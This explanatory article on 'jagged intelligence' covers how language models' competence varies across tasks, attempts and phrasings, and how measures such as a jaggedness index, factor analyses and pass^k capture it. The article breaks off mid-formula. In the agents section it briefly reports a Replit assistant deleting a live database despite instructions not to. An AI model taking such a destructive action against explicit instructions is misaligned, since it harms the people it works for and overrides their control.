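# Erratic and consistent competence in language models, and how observers judge AI progress

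## Four ways a language model's competence can be erratic

Erratic competence is the tendency of a language model to do expert work on some tasks while failing others that most people find easy, or to solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers, journalists and users usually call it "jagged intelligence". The term covers at least four properties: a model's results may vary from task to task, from one attempt to the next, with the phrasing of a request, and in ways nobody can foresee. Each property needs its own measurement and remedy, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

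### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. Developers build a language model by training a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, to guess the next word in vast amounts of text. After each guess, a training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Further training, much of it guided by people who compare answers, turns the word predictor into a chatbot.

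An agent is a language model that takes many steps toward a goal, using tools such as a code editor or a company database. Its mistakes can directly cause damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K, for instance, has more than eight thousand primary-school word problems, and FrontierMath has several hundred mathematics problems that range up to research level. Developers usually report accuracy, the share of items a model gets right.

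### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a chatbot normally picks each token at random according to the computed probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the likelier token rises to about 69%, and at 2 it falls to about 55%. At a temperature of zero the program always takes the most probable token. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, one early difference can lead to two quite different replies.

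A language model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, which should make them identical. The engineer Horace He worked out why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025. Computers round their numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,230 + 4 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up long sums. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a calculation, which is enough to change the token the model picks when two are almost tied.

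Thinking Machines tested this by sending one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. The developers of SGLang, another program for running models, adopted the same diagnosis in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

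Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the Feynman reply were correct at the point where they split. Different text does not necessarily mean a different result, and the result is what matters when judging competence.

### Four properties and how they come apart

A model's competence is uneven when its performance, compared with people's, varies greatly from task to task. Helen Toner gave an example in her October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The leading models of 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, correctly answered around half the questions in GPQA, a benchmark of doctoral-level questions that a web search does not settle. But they struggled to tell whether the lines in a simple drawing crossed once or twice.

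A model is inconsistent if it gets different outcomes when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. For example, an agent is inconsistent if it approves a refund on one run and denies the identical request on the next, regardless of which decision is right.

A model is sensitive to wording if it performs differently when someone rephrases a request without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". A less clear case is a study Mitchell describes in The Yale Review, in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse. The remarks added information without changing the correct answers, so the result shows that the models were easily distracted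 at least as much as it shows sensitivity to wording.

Failure is unforeseeable when nobody can tell beforehand which attempts will go wrong. A warning might come from the model or from the user's own knowledge of it. Rabanser and colleagues examine warnings from the model, asking whether its stated confidence matches its rate of success, a property called calibration, and whether its confidence is lower when it fails than when it succeeds. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, focuses more on what users know. Users see benchmark scores and anecdotes, from which they can learn little about their particular task.

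Accuracy does not capture most of these distinctions. Suppose two models each score 80% on the same ten tasks. The steady model solves the same eight tasks every time and never the other two, while the wavering model solves each of the ten on four attempts out of five. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot separate such cases, yet a user should treat the two models very differently. A user of the steady model should learn which two tasks to avoid, since retrying them is useless. The wavering model has no particular tasks to avoid, and retrying works well as long as someone can recognise a correct answer.

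Each property can occur without the others, as a hypothetical office shows. The staff use a program to add up invoices, draft letters and read handwritten receipts, and they do all three jobs about equally well themselves.

- The program is uneven and nothing else if it handles invoices and letters perfectly but fails every receipt, on every attempt and however the staff phrase the request. They all know this and read the receipts themselves.
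- It is merely inconsistent if it succeeds seven times in ten at each kind of job, and the same invoice can come out right at nine o'clock and wrong at ten. Phrasing makes no difference, and a warning light comes on during every bad run.
- If it does all three jobs well when the staff give a command and badly when they ask a question, it is sensitive to wording. It behaves this way every time, and the manual explains the rule.
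- Its failures are unforeseeable, and that is its only fault, if it gets 95 documents in 100 right for each kind of job and gives the same result on the same document every time, in whatever words the staff ask. The five it gets wrong look like all the others, and it reports the same confidence on them.

If each document in the last case counts as a separate task, the five failures are unevenness on a finer scale. A claim that a model is uneven therefore always depends on the chosen set of tasks. The model's scores on that set make up its capability profile.

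Unevenness and inconsistency can also occur separately in more familiar cases. A pocket calculator is extremely uneven, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of anything else, but it is perfectly consistent. Someone who answers true-or-false questions by tossing a coin will score about half in both history and chemistry, so their performance is even, but they will give different answers on a second round.

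The calculator also suggests why unevenness alone troubles people so little, since its limits are obvious from its keys. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, considered the comparison inadequate because language models perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained them for, and it often takes a human expert to find out which ones they can do (quoted in Willison, 2025).

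Gans quantifies the burden of that search with a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres and eight. The long spans sag dangerously. An engineer who averages the spans gets five metres. A person walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who cannot see the supports and tolerates at most six metres should refuse to cross, although the engineer's average looks safe. On the same bridge, a walker who can see the supports may use the short spans and stay off the long ones.

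The mathematical model behind this image treats tasks as points on a line. Gans assumes that a language model has the right answer at scattered points and must interpolate between them. If its nearest known points are a and b, the expected squared error at a task x between them is (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a). This is zero at either end and reaches a quarter of the gap's length in the middle. The line is a simplification, and Gans offers the mathematical model as a way to reason about users' choices, not as a description of any actual system.

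Reliability is the broader term for how dependably a model performs. It covers consistency, robustness, predictable failure and limited harm when the model fails. Rabanser and colleagues drew these four components from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have long demanded them. They deliberately left out unevenness so that they could measure reliability separately from capability, since a very capable system can be unreliable and a modest one can be highly reliable within its limits.

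### Where the vocabulary comes from

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to give computers an adult's performance on intelligence tests or at checkers than a one-year-old's skill at perception and movement. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) traces the idea from Moravec through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which did well at complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Moravec contrasted whole families of ability, so anyone who has learned the contrast can guess fairly well whether a new task will be easy or hard for a computer.

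The newer terms describe a pattern that is harder to predict. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and their co-authors introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" in a September 2023 paper about an experiment with management consultants. They meant that AI easily does some tasks but cannot do others that seem about equally difficult. Toner explains this with a version of Mollick's diagram, in which a smooth line joins tasks that look equally hard to people, and the limit of what AI can do zigzags across it.

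The term "jagged intelligence" came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. According to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Karpathy posted it online on 25 July 2024 with the example of a model that could not identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper. Karpathy answered that he might have come across the paper before, and O'Toole thinks it probably inspired the phrase. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026), a New York Times story, had brought the term to general readers by April 2026. It contrasted AI's performance in olympiad mathematics with chatbots' advice to walk to a repair shop when the car itself had to be taken there.

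The word "jagged" has also taken on more meanings. Mitchell counts trouble with reworded questions as a clear illustration of jaggedness. Gans uses the term both for confident errors that follow a small change of phrasing and for users' inability to predict those errors. A writer who calls a model jagged may therefore mean any of several properties. "Unevenness" is narrower and refers only to differences between tasks.

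### People are uneven too

A sceptic may answer that none of this is unique to machines. Nobody is equally good at everything, and humanity as a whole has striking weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists a very limited working memory, slow arithmetic, and a tendency to lose skills and facts soon after learning them. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and no one takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence, so the sceptic may see no reason to hold a miscounted pair of lines against a model.

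The usual reply is that human abilities are correlated and a model's are not, or not in the same way. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one cognitive test tended to do well on others, a finding recalled in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*. Karpathy contrasted models with people in 2024, in remarks that The Indian Express printed, saying that people's knowledge and problem-solving are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead side with the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have a number of fairly separate intellectual abilities. But the reply doesn't depend on people having a single general intelligence. It requires only that closely related skills go together, so that someone who wins medals in mathematics can be trusted to compare two decimals,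 and Gardner's view hardly conflicts with that.

Morris and colleagues call a model jagged when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human pattern. Because individuals differ, they compare the model with a whole population of people, and they accept that even a population is better at some things than others. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the population counts as smooth, and so does a model that is better than people by the same margin at everything. They propose a jaggedness index to express in one number how far a model departs from the human pattern.

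This departure from the human pattern matters because many arrangements assume that pattern. A licensing exam, for example, tests a few skills and assumes that people who have them also have the rest. In *On Jaggedness*, Dominic Coey grants that people are jagged relative to one another, but worries that AI may be jagged in a way that institutions cannot handle. His example is a system that is good at explaining biological weapons and bad at judging the intentions of the person asking.

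This answer makes the concept relative to humans, as Morris and colleagues openly say. Critics question using humans as the standard. The data scientist Colin Fraser first drew human ability as a circle, with AI ability as a spiky star laid over it, and then redrew human ability as another star. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes should not be the standard. They prefer the terms "familiar" and "strange" intelligence, which make the human viewpoint explicit and imply no ranking.

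A forum post, *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)*, goes further, arguing that a "general" profile is one that fits the jobs and tools society has built around people, and that if agents come to outnumber people, human abilities may be the ones that look spiky. One commenter objected that people can build a one-gigawatt power plant without language models, while models could not build one without people, even with robots. The poster conceded some real difference in generality but attributed much of the expected failure to poor vision, clumsy use of new tools and a tendency to repeat failed approaches, all of which better supporting software could reduce. People have had millennia to build tools that suit them, while agents have had perhaps two years. Neither side cited an experiment. The power plant example does show that one can compare people and models by what they get done, without asking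 how closely the models resemble people.

Some apparent valleys may also come from how models are compared with humans. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because the question confused her, and a model may similarly fail a test because it could not produce the required answer format. Human participants often get instructions and practice trials, while researchers test models without them.

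These objections limit what unevenness can show, but the human pattern of abilities is still the right comparison for an employer who wonders whether a model could take over a clerk's work. It is a poor guide to how intelligent a model is overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem right that one bizarre failure does not disprove general ability, any more than a high IQ score proves it.

The other three properties depend on people to different degrees. Inconsistency hardly depends on them, since anyone can run a model twice on a task with a definite answer and compare the results. Sensitivity to wording depends on human judgment of which phrasings mean the same thing, and a model may respond to differences that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe a parallel in image recognition, where Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that programs that seemed to misread doctored pictures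 were responding consistently to features invisible to the human eye. Whether a failure was foreseeable depends on the observer, since a user with months of practice on one model may predict failures that surprise a newcomer.

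## Measuring how uneven a model is across tasks

Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% (13.2 out of 15) on a mathematics contest for strong school pupils and 41% on a set of visual puzzles. The gap of 47 percentage points means little without knowing how hard the two tests are. Human entrants averaged 42% in the contest, while people who tried the puzzles averaged 64%. Measuring unevenness requires putting such scores on a common scale, and the main proposals use human results to do this.

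### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues set out a procedure in January 2026. It begins with a choice of tasks, for which they offer three frameworks:

- **Cognitive abilities**, such as memory and reasoning. Psychologists' lists have about ten to twenty broad categories, few enough to show on one chart. But nobody has established that a model's score on a memory test predicts its practical work, and a list drawn from human psychology may leave out skills that only machines have.
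- **Practical skills**, such as coding and writing. These mean more to a buyer, but a full list is unmanageable. One American database has 232 work activities and a European one about 14,000 skills, and any short selection from them is somewhat arbitrary.
- **Deployed uses**, meaning the tasks for which people actually use models. These may matter most to policymakers, but they shift with the economy, and data on them always arrive late.

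The next choice is whether to compare the model with average adults or with experts. Results for average adults are easier to find, but results for experts are more informative about jobs and safety. In either case, the people work without aids. Calculators and search engines could considerably change the scores of both people and models, so Morris and colleagues suggest also measuring complete systems with their tools.

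Each of the model's scores then becomes a z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. A z-score of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average, which puts it ahead of about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve.

Some z-scores would be enormous because models far outperform people at certain tasks, and a task that no person can do at all might give an infinite z-score. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores at a limit C. If C is 3, which they suggest as an example, scores above 3 become 3 and scores below −3 become −3.

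The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. With N tasks and an average z-score of z̄,

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² ].

J is zero if the model has the same z-score on every task. It reaches its maximum, C, if half the z-scores are at the upper limit and half at the lower. J doesn't measure how good the model is, so readers need the average as well.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. The first test is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), on which people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. The second is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

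| Model | AIME score | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | z-score | Average z-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. For the older model that is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50, and for the newer one it is (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91. The newer model was better at both tasks but gained much more in visual reasoning, the weaker task, so J fell by about 0.6.

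The two tasks illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to show a trend. Morris and colleagues call the scenario simplified and do not endorse the two benchmarks. Their sample chart of a five-task profile uses real scores for these two tasks and made-up scores for the other three. Google has since replaced both models.

A fuller index would need tests that cover many abilities, with human results for each. In March, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, proposed a framework for comparing AI systems with human cognitive abilities. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in a post on the company's blog, also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI*, and launched a hackathon to build the tests.

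### How the choices change the result

The two human baselines in the example come from different groups. AIME entrants have already done well in an earlier contest, whereas the puzzle scores come from ordinary people. If ordinary adults sat the AIME, most would probably score close to zero, and both models' z-scores in mathematics would reach the limit of 3. J would still fall, from about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to about 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, but the newer model would look almost as uneven as the older one does in the published example.

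Each test also has a maximum z-score. On the AIME, where the top score is 15, it is (15 − 6.24)/3.5, or 2.50. On the puzzles it is only 1.57. A model that answered every question on both tests correctly would therefore have a J of 0.47 and count as somewhat jagged. These limits also affect comparisons over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor could gain at most 0.5 in mathematics but up to 2.6 in visual reasoning, so any large improvement would necessarily narrow the gap.

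J depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If someone divided mathematics into nine tasks and left visual reasoning as one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on all nine, its J would drop from 1.50 to 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, although the model had not changed. In general, if a share p of the tasks has one z-score and the rest have a z-score d lower, J = d√(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the tasks are in each group. A developer could therefore make a model look more even by adding tasks of the kind it was already good at.

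Dividing every task more finely, by contrast, usually raises J, because the score for a broad task is an average that may hide large differences. A model with a z-score of 1 in both law and medicine has a J of zero. If each field turns out to consist of one part at 3 and another at −1, J for the four parts is 2. When all the broad tasks have equally many parts, and each broad z-score is the average of its parts, the new J² equals the old J² plus the average variance within the broad tasks, so J cannot fall. Finer division also leaves fewer questions per task, and with only a few questions per task, luck will make even a model that is equally good at everything look somewhat uneven.

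Clipping can make an uneven model look even. A model with raw z-scores of 4 and 8 gets 3 and 3 when C is 3, so J is zero, although the unclipped spread is 2. An employer who needs only human-level work may not care, since the model is far above people at both tasks. The hidden difference matters more to someone watching for sudden jumps in a dangerous skill, one of the uses Morris and colleagues have in mind. As models pass people on more tasks, more scores will reach the limit, and J will fall for that reason alone.

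Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which correspond to z-scores of 2.3 and 3.1. This gives the limit a clear meaning but still flattens high scores. They also mention methods based on the median absolute deviation, which extreme values hardly affect. As a measure of spread, however, it could miss large differences between tasks. If a model has a z-score of 2 on six tasks and −3 on four, its median absolute deviation is zero. It seems safer to publish the unclipped profile alongside J and to recalculate J with other limits and other sets of tasks.

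A model's J should be compared with a typical person's J rather than with zero, because people are uneven too. People's scores on different ability tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). For N tests with an average correlation of r, the expected value of J² is (1 − r)(N − 1)/N, so a typical person's J is about 0.7 for a long list of tests and about 0.5 for two. Gemini 3 Pro, at 0.91 on two tasks, was more uneven than most people but not extremely so, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was about three times as uneven as a typical person.

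In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose a measure that doesn't use a human baseline. They order tasks by difficulty, which they tie to the resources needed to solve them, and plot a model's success rate against difficulty. They consider a model general if it solves nearly every task up to some level of difficulty and few beyond it, and specialised if its successes are scattered across the range. They compute the spread of successes over difficulty, S, and define generality as 1/S.

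Their formula can give a model a lower generality score just because it is stronger. For a model that solves every task up to difficulty H and none beyond, S² is H³/12. Doubling H from 1 to 2 cuts generality from about 3.5 to 1.2, although the stronger model has an equally clean cut-off and can do everything the weaker one can. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing models of similar strength. It also needs a scale of difficulty that holds for language models, which is hard to build because their pattern of successes is odd.

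### Most benchmarks rank models in a similar order

Language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate even more strongly than human abilities do. The research group Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

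Many researchers summarise such data with principal component analysis. They arrange the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. If all the benchmarks rank the models alike, this component accounts for most of the variation in the grid. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

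For language models most of the figures are higher. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard and found that the first component explained 79% of the variation among 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method, factor analysis, and found a share of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, and Krakauer got 90% from a small sample of 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the lowest share, about half. It used a wider range of benchmarks and filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar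 models.

Part of this general factor reflects when models were released. Almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, so samples that cover many years produce high correlations. When Krakauer removed the upward trend from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the true reduction could be between zero and about 33 points. Size has a similar effect among open models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

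A sizeable general factor seems to survive these corrections, but it does not explain all the variation in scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined more than 4,000 open models and settled on a structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that as models grow, improvement on one benchmark can come with worse performance on another. In Epoch AI's data, a small and only borderline significant second component separated models that were good at agent tasks from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models at the agent end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Dhar and colleagues show that ARC-AGI ranks models quite differently from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

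Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three with another that found one, and attributes such conflicts to data that do not meet the preconditions for factor analysis. One precondition is that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and AI may need a different one.

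Zhu's results suggest that the number of factors needed also depends on what they are used for. Using a standard rule for counting factors, Zhu found only one. But when Zhu left out one benchmark of professional or agentic work at a time and predicted it from the others, three factors did slightly better than a plain average, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. The three factors did better with linear methods, which fitted the data best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

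Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a strong general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. If the contingent view is right, models could remain weak for a long time at a task that no developer has worked on, even as the general factor rises.

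### Why a general factor leaves room for deep weak spots

A model can be very uneven across tasks even if one number predicts most of its scores, because the general factor describes differences between models, not differences between tasks within one model. Three imaginary models show how both kinds of difference can be large at once.

| Model | Mathematics (z-score) | Visual reasoning (z-score) | J |
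|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The models' scores on the mathematics and visual reasoning tests have a correlation of exactly 1, so a single component explains all the variation between models. Yet compared with people, every model is four standard deviations worse at visual reasoning than at mathematics.

The gap disappears because the analysis first subtracts each benchmark's average across the models. That average is 2 for mathematics and −2 for visual reasoning, so subtracting it leaves −1, 0 and 1 in both columns. Any weakness that all the models share is removed in the same way. Researchers usually also divide each column by its standard deviation, as Zhu did, which hides differences in how fast scores improve. If the mathematics scores were 0, 1.5 and 3 and the visual reasoning scores were −3, −2.9 and −2.8, the correlation would still be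 1, although the gap grows from 3 to 5.8.

A test on which every model scores zero contributes nothing to the analysis, because the scores don't vary. A study of the general factor is therefore least able to detect the models' worst weaknesses.

The same limit applies to any single scale of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, works well for comparing models released years apart, even when the older tests have become too easy. It also gives the expected score on each benchmark for a model at a given level. But it does not compare those scores with human scores, so a user cannot tell from a model's index which tasks the model does worse than a person.

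Because the general factor is strong, a buyer should probably expect competing models of similar overall ability to share many of their weaknesses. If one factor explained everything, two models with the same overall score would have identical profiles, and a customer could not avoid a weakness by switching to an equally capable rival. Real models differ more than that, as the Claude pattern suggests.

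### A profile based on human psychology

The best-known capability profile, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), shows a weakness shared by successive models. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on how people's test scores correlate. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

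| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these figures do not describe the systems of late 2026. They still show how much information a profile of separate scores can add to a total. GPT-5's total was more than twice GPT-4's, but it still scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. A factor analysis of these two models would drop that row because both scored zero.

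Unlike the jaggedness index, the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues in effect caps scores at the human level. A model earns all ten points in mathematics once it has mastered what a highly proficient educated adult can do, and it cannot earn more by proving new theorems. The profile is therefore good at exposing weaknesses but does not measure superhuman skills. As a percentage of the maximum for each ability, the standard deviation of the ten scores is 27 points for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-5. Unevenness thus rose slightly between these two models, whereas it fell between the two Gemini models on two tasks. Determining whether unevenness is growing or shrinking in general would require much broader data.

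The scores don't come from a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples and invite people to grade systems themselves with the best tests available. In one example, a model has to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Having no fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test, but two careful graders could arrive at different totals.

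Workarounds, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", are the hardest to judge. A model without long-term memory can reread a huge amount of text each time it answers, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. They argue that such methods are inefficient, fail on work that takes days or weeks, and make models seem more general than they are. An employer might reply that what matters is the work a model gets done, and that a clerk who keeps good notes does not need a good memory. The definition is also unclear about how much help is allowed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition's precise human standard but notes that it does not say whether performance in response to prompts is enough.

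The ten abilities may not be the right categories for models, because they reflect which skills go together in people, and other skills may go together in models. The human scheme groups school arithmetic with competition mathematics. After removing the general factor from his small sample, Krakauer found that competition mathematics went with doctoral-level science questions, while school arithmetic went with writing code.

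### Averages, weak points and whole jobs

The most common criticism of the Hendrycks score is that it adds up scores for separate abilities, so a high score on one can offset a zero on another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. Its speed alone earns it nine points, but it is doubtful that a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They write that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, that other weights would be reasonable, and that people should report the whole profile with the total.

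Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes how the scores are combined. The ordinary average belongs to a family of generalised means,

M = [ (1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p),

where the s are the n ability scores and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores weigh more heavily, and at very large negative values only the lowest score counts. Fourati averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5, which starts from 58% in Fourati's version of the data, drops to 24%, and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%.

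The objection to simple averages is sound, but the new figures depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make many of these means zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one in a million. At p = 0, where M is the geometric mean, GPT-5 scores 16%. It would score about 31% if the replacement were one in a thousand, and nobody can say which tiny number best represents no memory. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, but two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by accident.

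If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30% and its other scores stayed the same, the ordinary average would rise by three points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. Which measure better reflects the improvement depends on what the model is for.

According to Coey, a model's best performance matters most when one success is enough, as in a search for a proof that others can check, and its worst performance matters most when one failure can be catastrophic. Many jobs lie in between, and Coey treats them as a series of tasks whose success rates multiply. In a job with two tasks, for example, a person might succeed at each 80% of the time, while a model succeeds at the first 99% of the time and the second 30%. The person would complete the whole job 64% of the time and the model about 30%. If the model did the first task and the person did the second, the rate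 would rise to about 79%.

The same uneven model is therefore the worst choice on its own but valuable when paired with a person. The gain depends on whether someone can easily separate the tasks and knows which ones to give the model. In a messy job, where strong and weak tasks are bundled together, the 30% may decide the outcome. J is the same in both cases because it is calculated only from the model's scores and doesn't account for how the work is organised.

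## Measuring whether a model performs the same way each time

Distinguishing a consistent agent from an erratic one requires repeated attempts at each task. Suppose both average 70% on the same ten tasks. The consistent agent solves the same seven every time, while the erratic agent has a 70% chance of solving each of the ten.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that an agent solves a task at least once in k attempts. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that it succeeds on all k. Researchers average both over the tasks in a benchmark. Pass@k became common in research on models that write code, where a developer can run tests on several attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where a customer normally gets only one answer. Its agent handles requests for a simulated shop or airline, and a program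 checks whether the agent left the database in the correct state.

Over five attempts, the two measures separate the steady agent from the wavering one:

| | Steady agent | Wavering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@5 | 0.70 | 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998 |
| pass^5 | 0.70 | 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17 |

Once an office's staff know which three tasks the steady agent fails, they can do those themselves and leave it the other seven, and all ten will come out right. With the wavering agent, if staff take over any three tasks, the chance that it gets the other seven all right is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. Someone has to check all seven, because the agent's past record doesn't help predict which ones it will get wrong.

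Where software can test each answer at almost no cost, the wavering agent is the better choice, since five attempts solve nearly every task.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends comparing agents by cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts and of the effort spent reviewing results. If both agents try all ten tasks, each needs 10/7, or about 1.43, attempts per success. Withdrawing the three tasks that the steady agent always fails cuts its figure to 1. The wavering agent's figure stays at 1.43 whichever tasks it gets, and the office's cost of reviewing every result is added to that.

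Nobody knows an agent's true chance of success, so researchers estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k)/(n choose k) and pass^k = (c choose k)/(n choose k),

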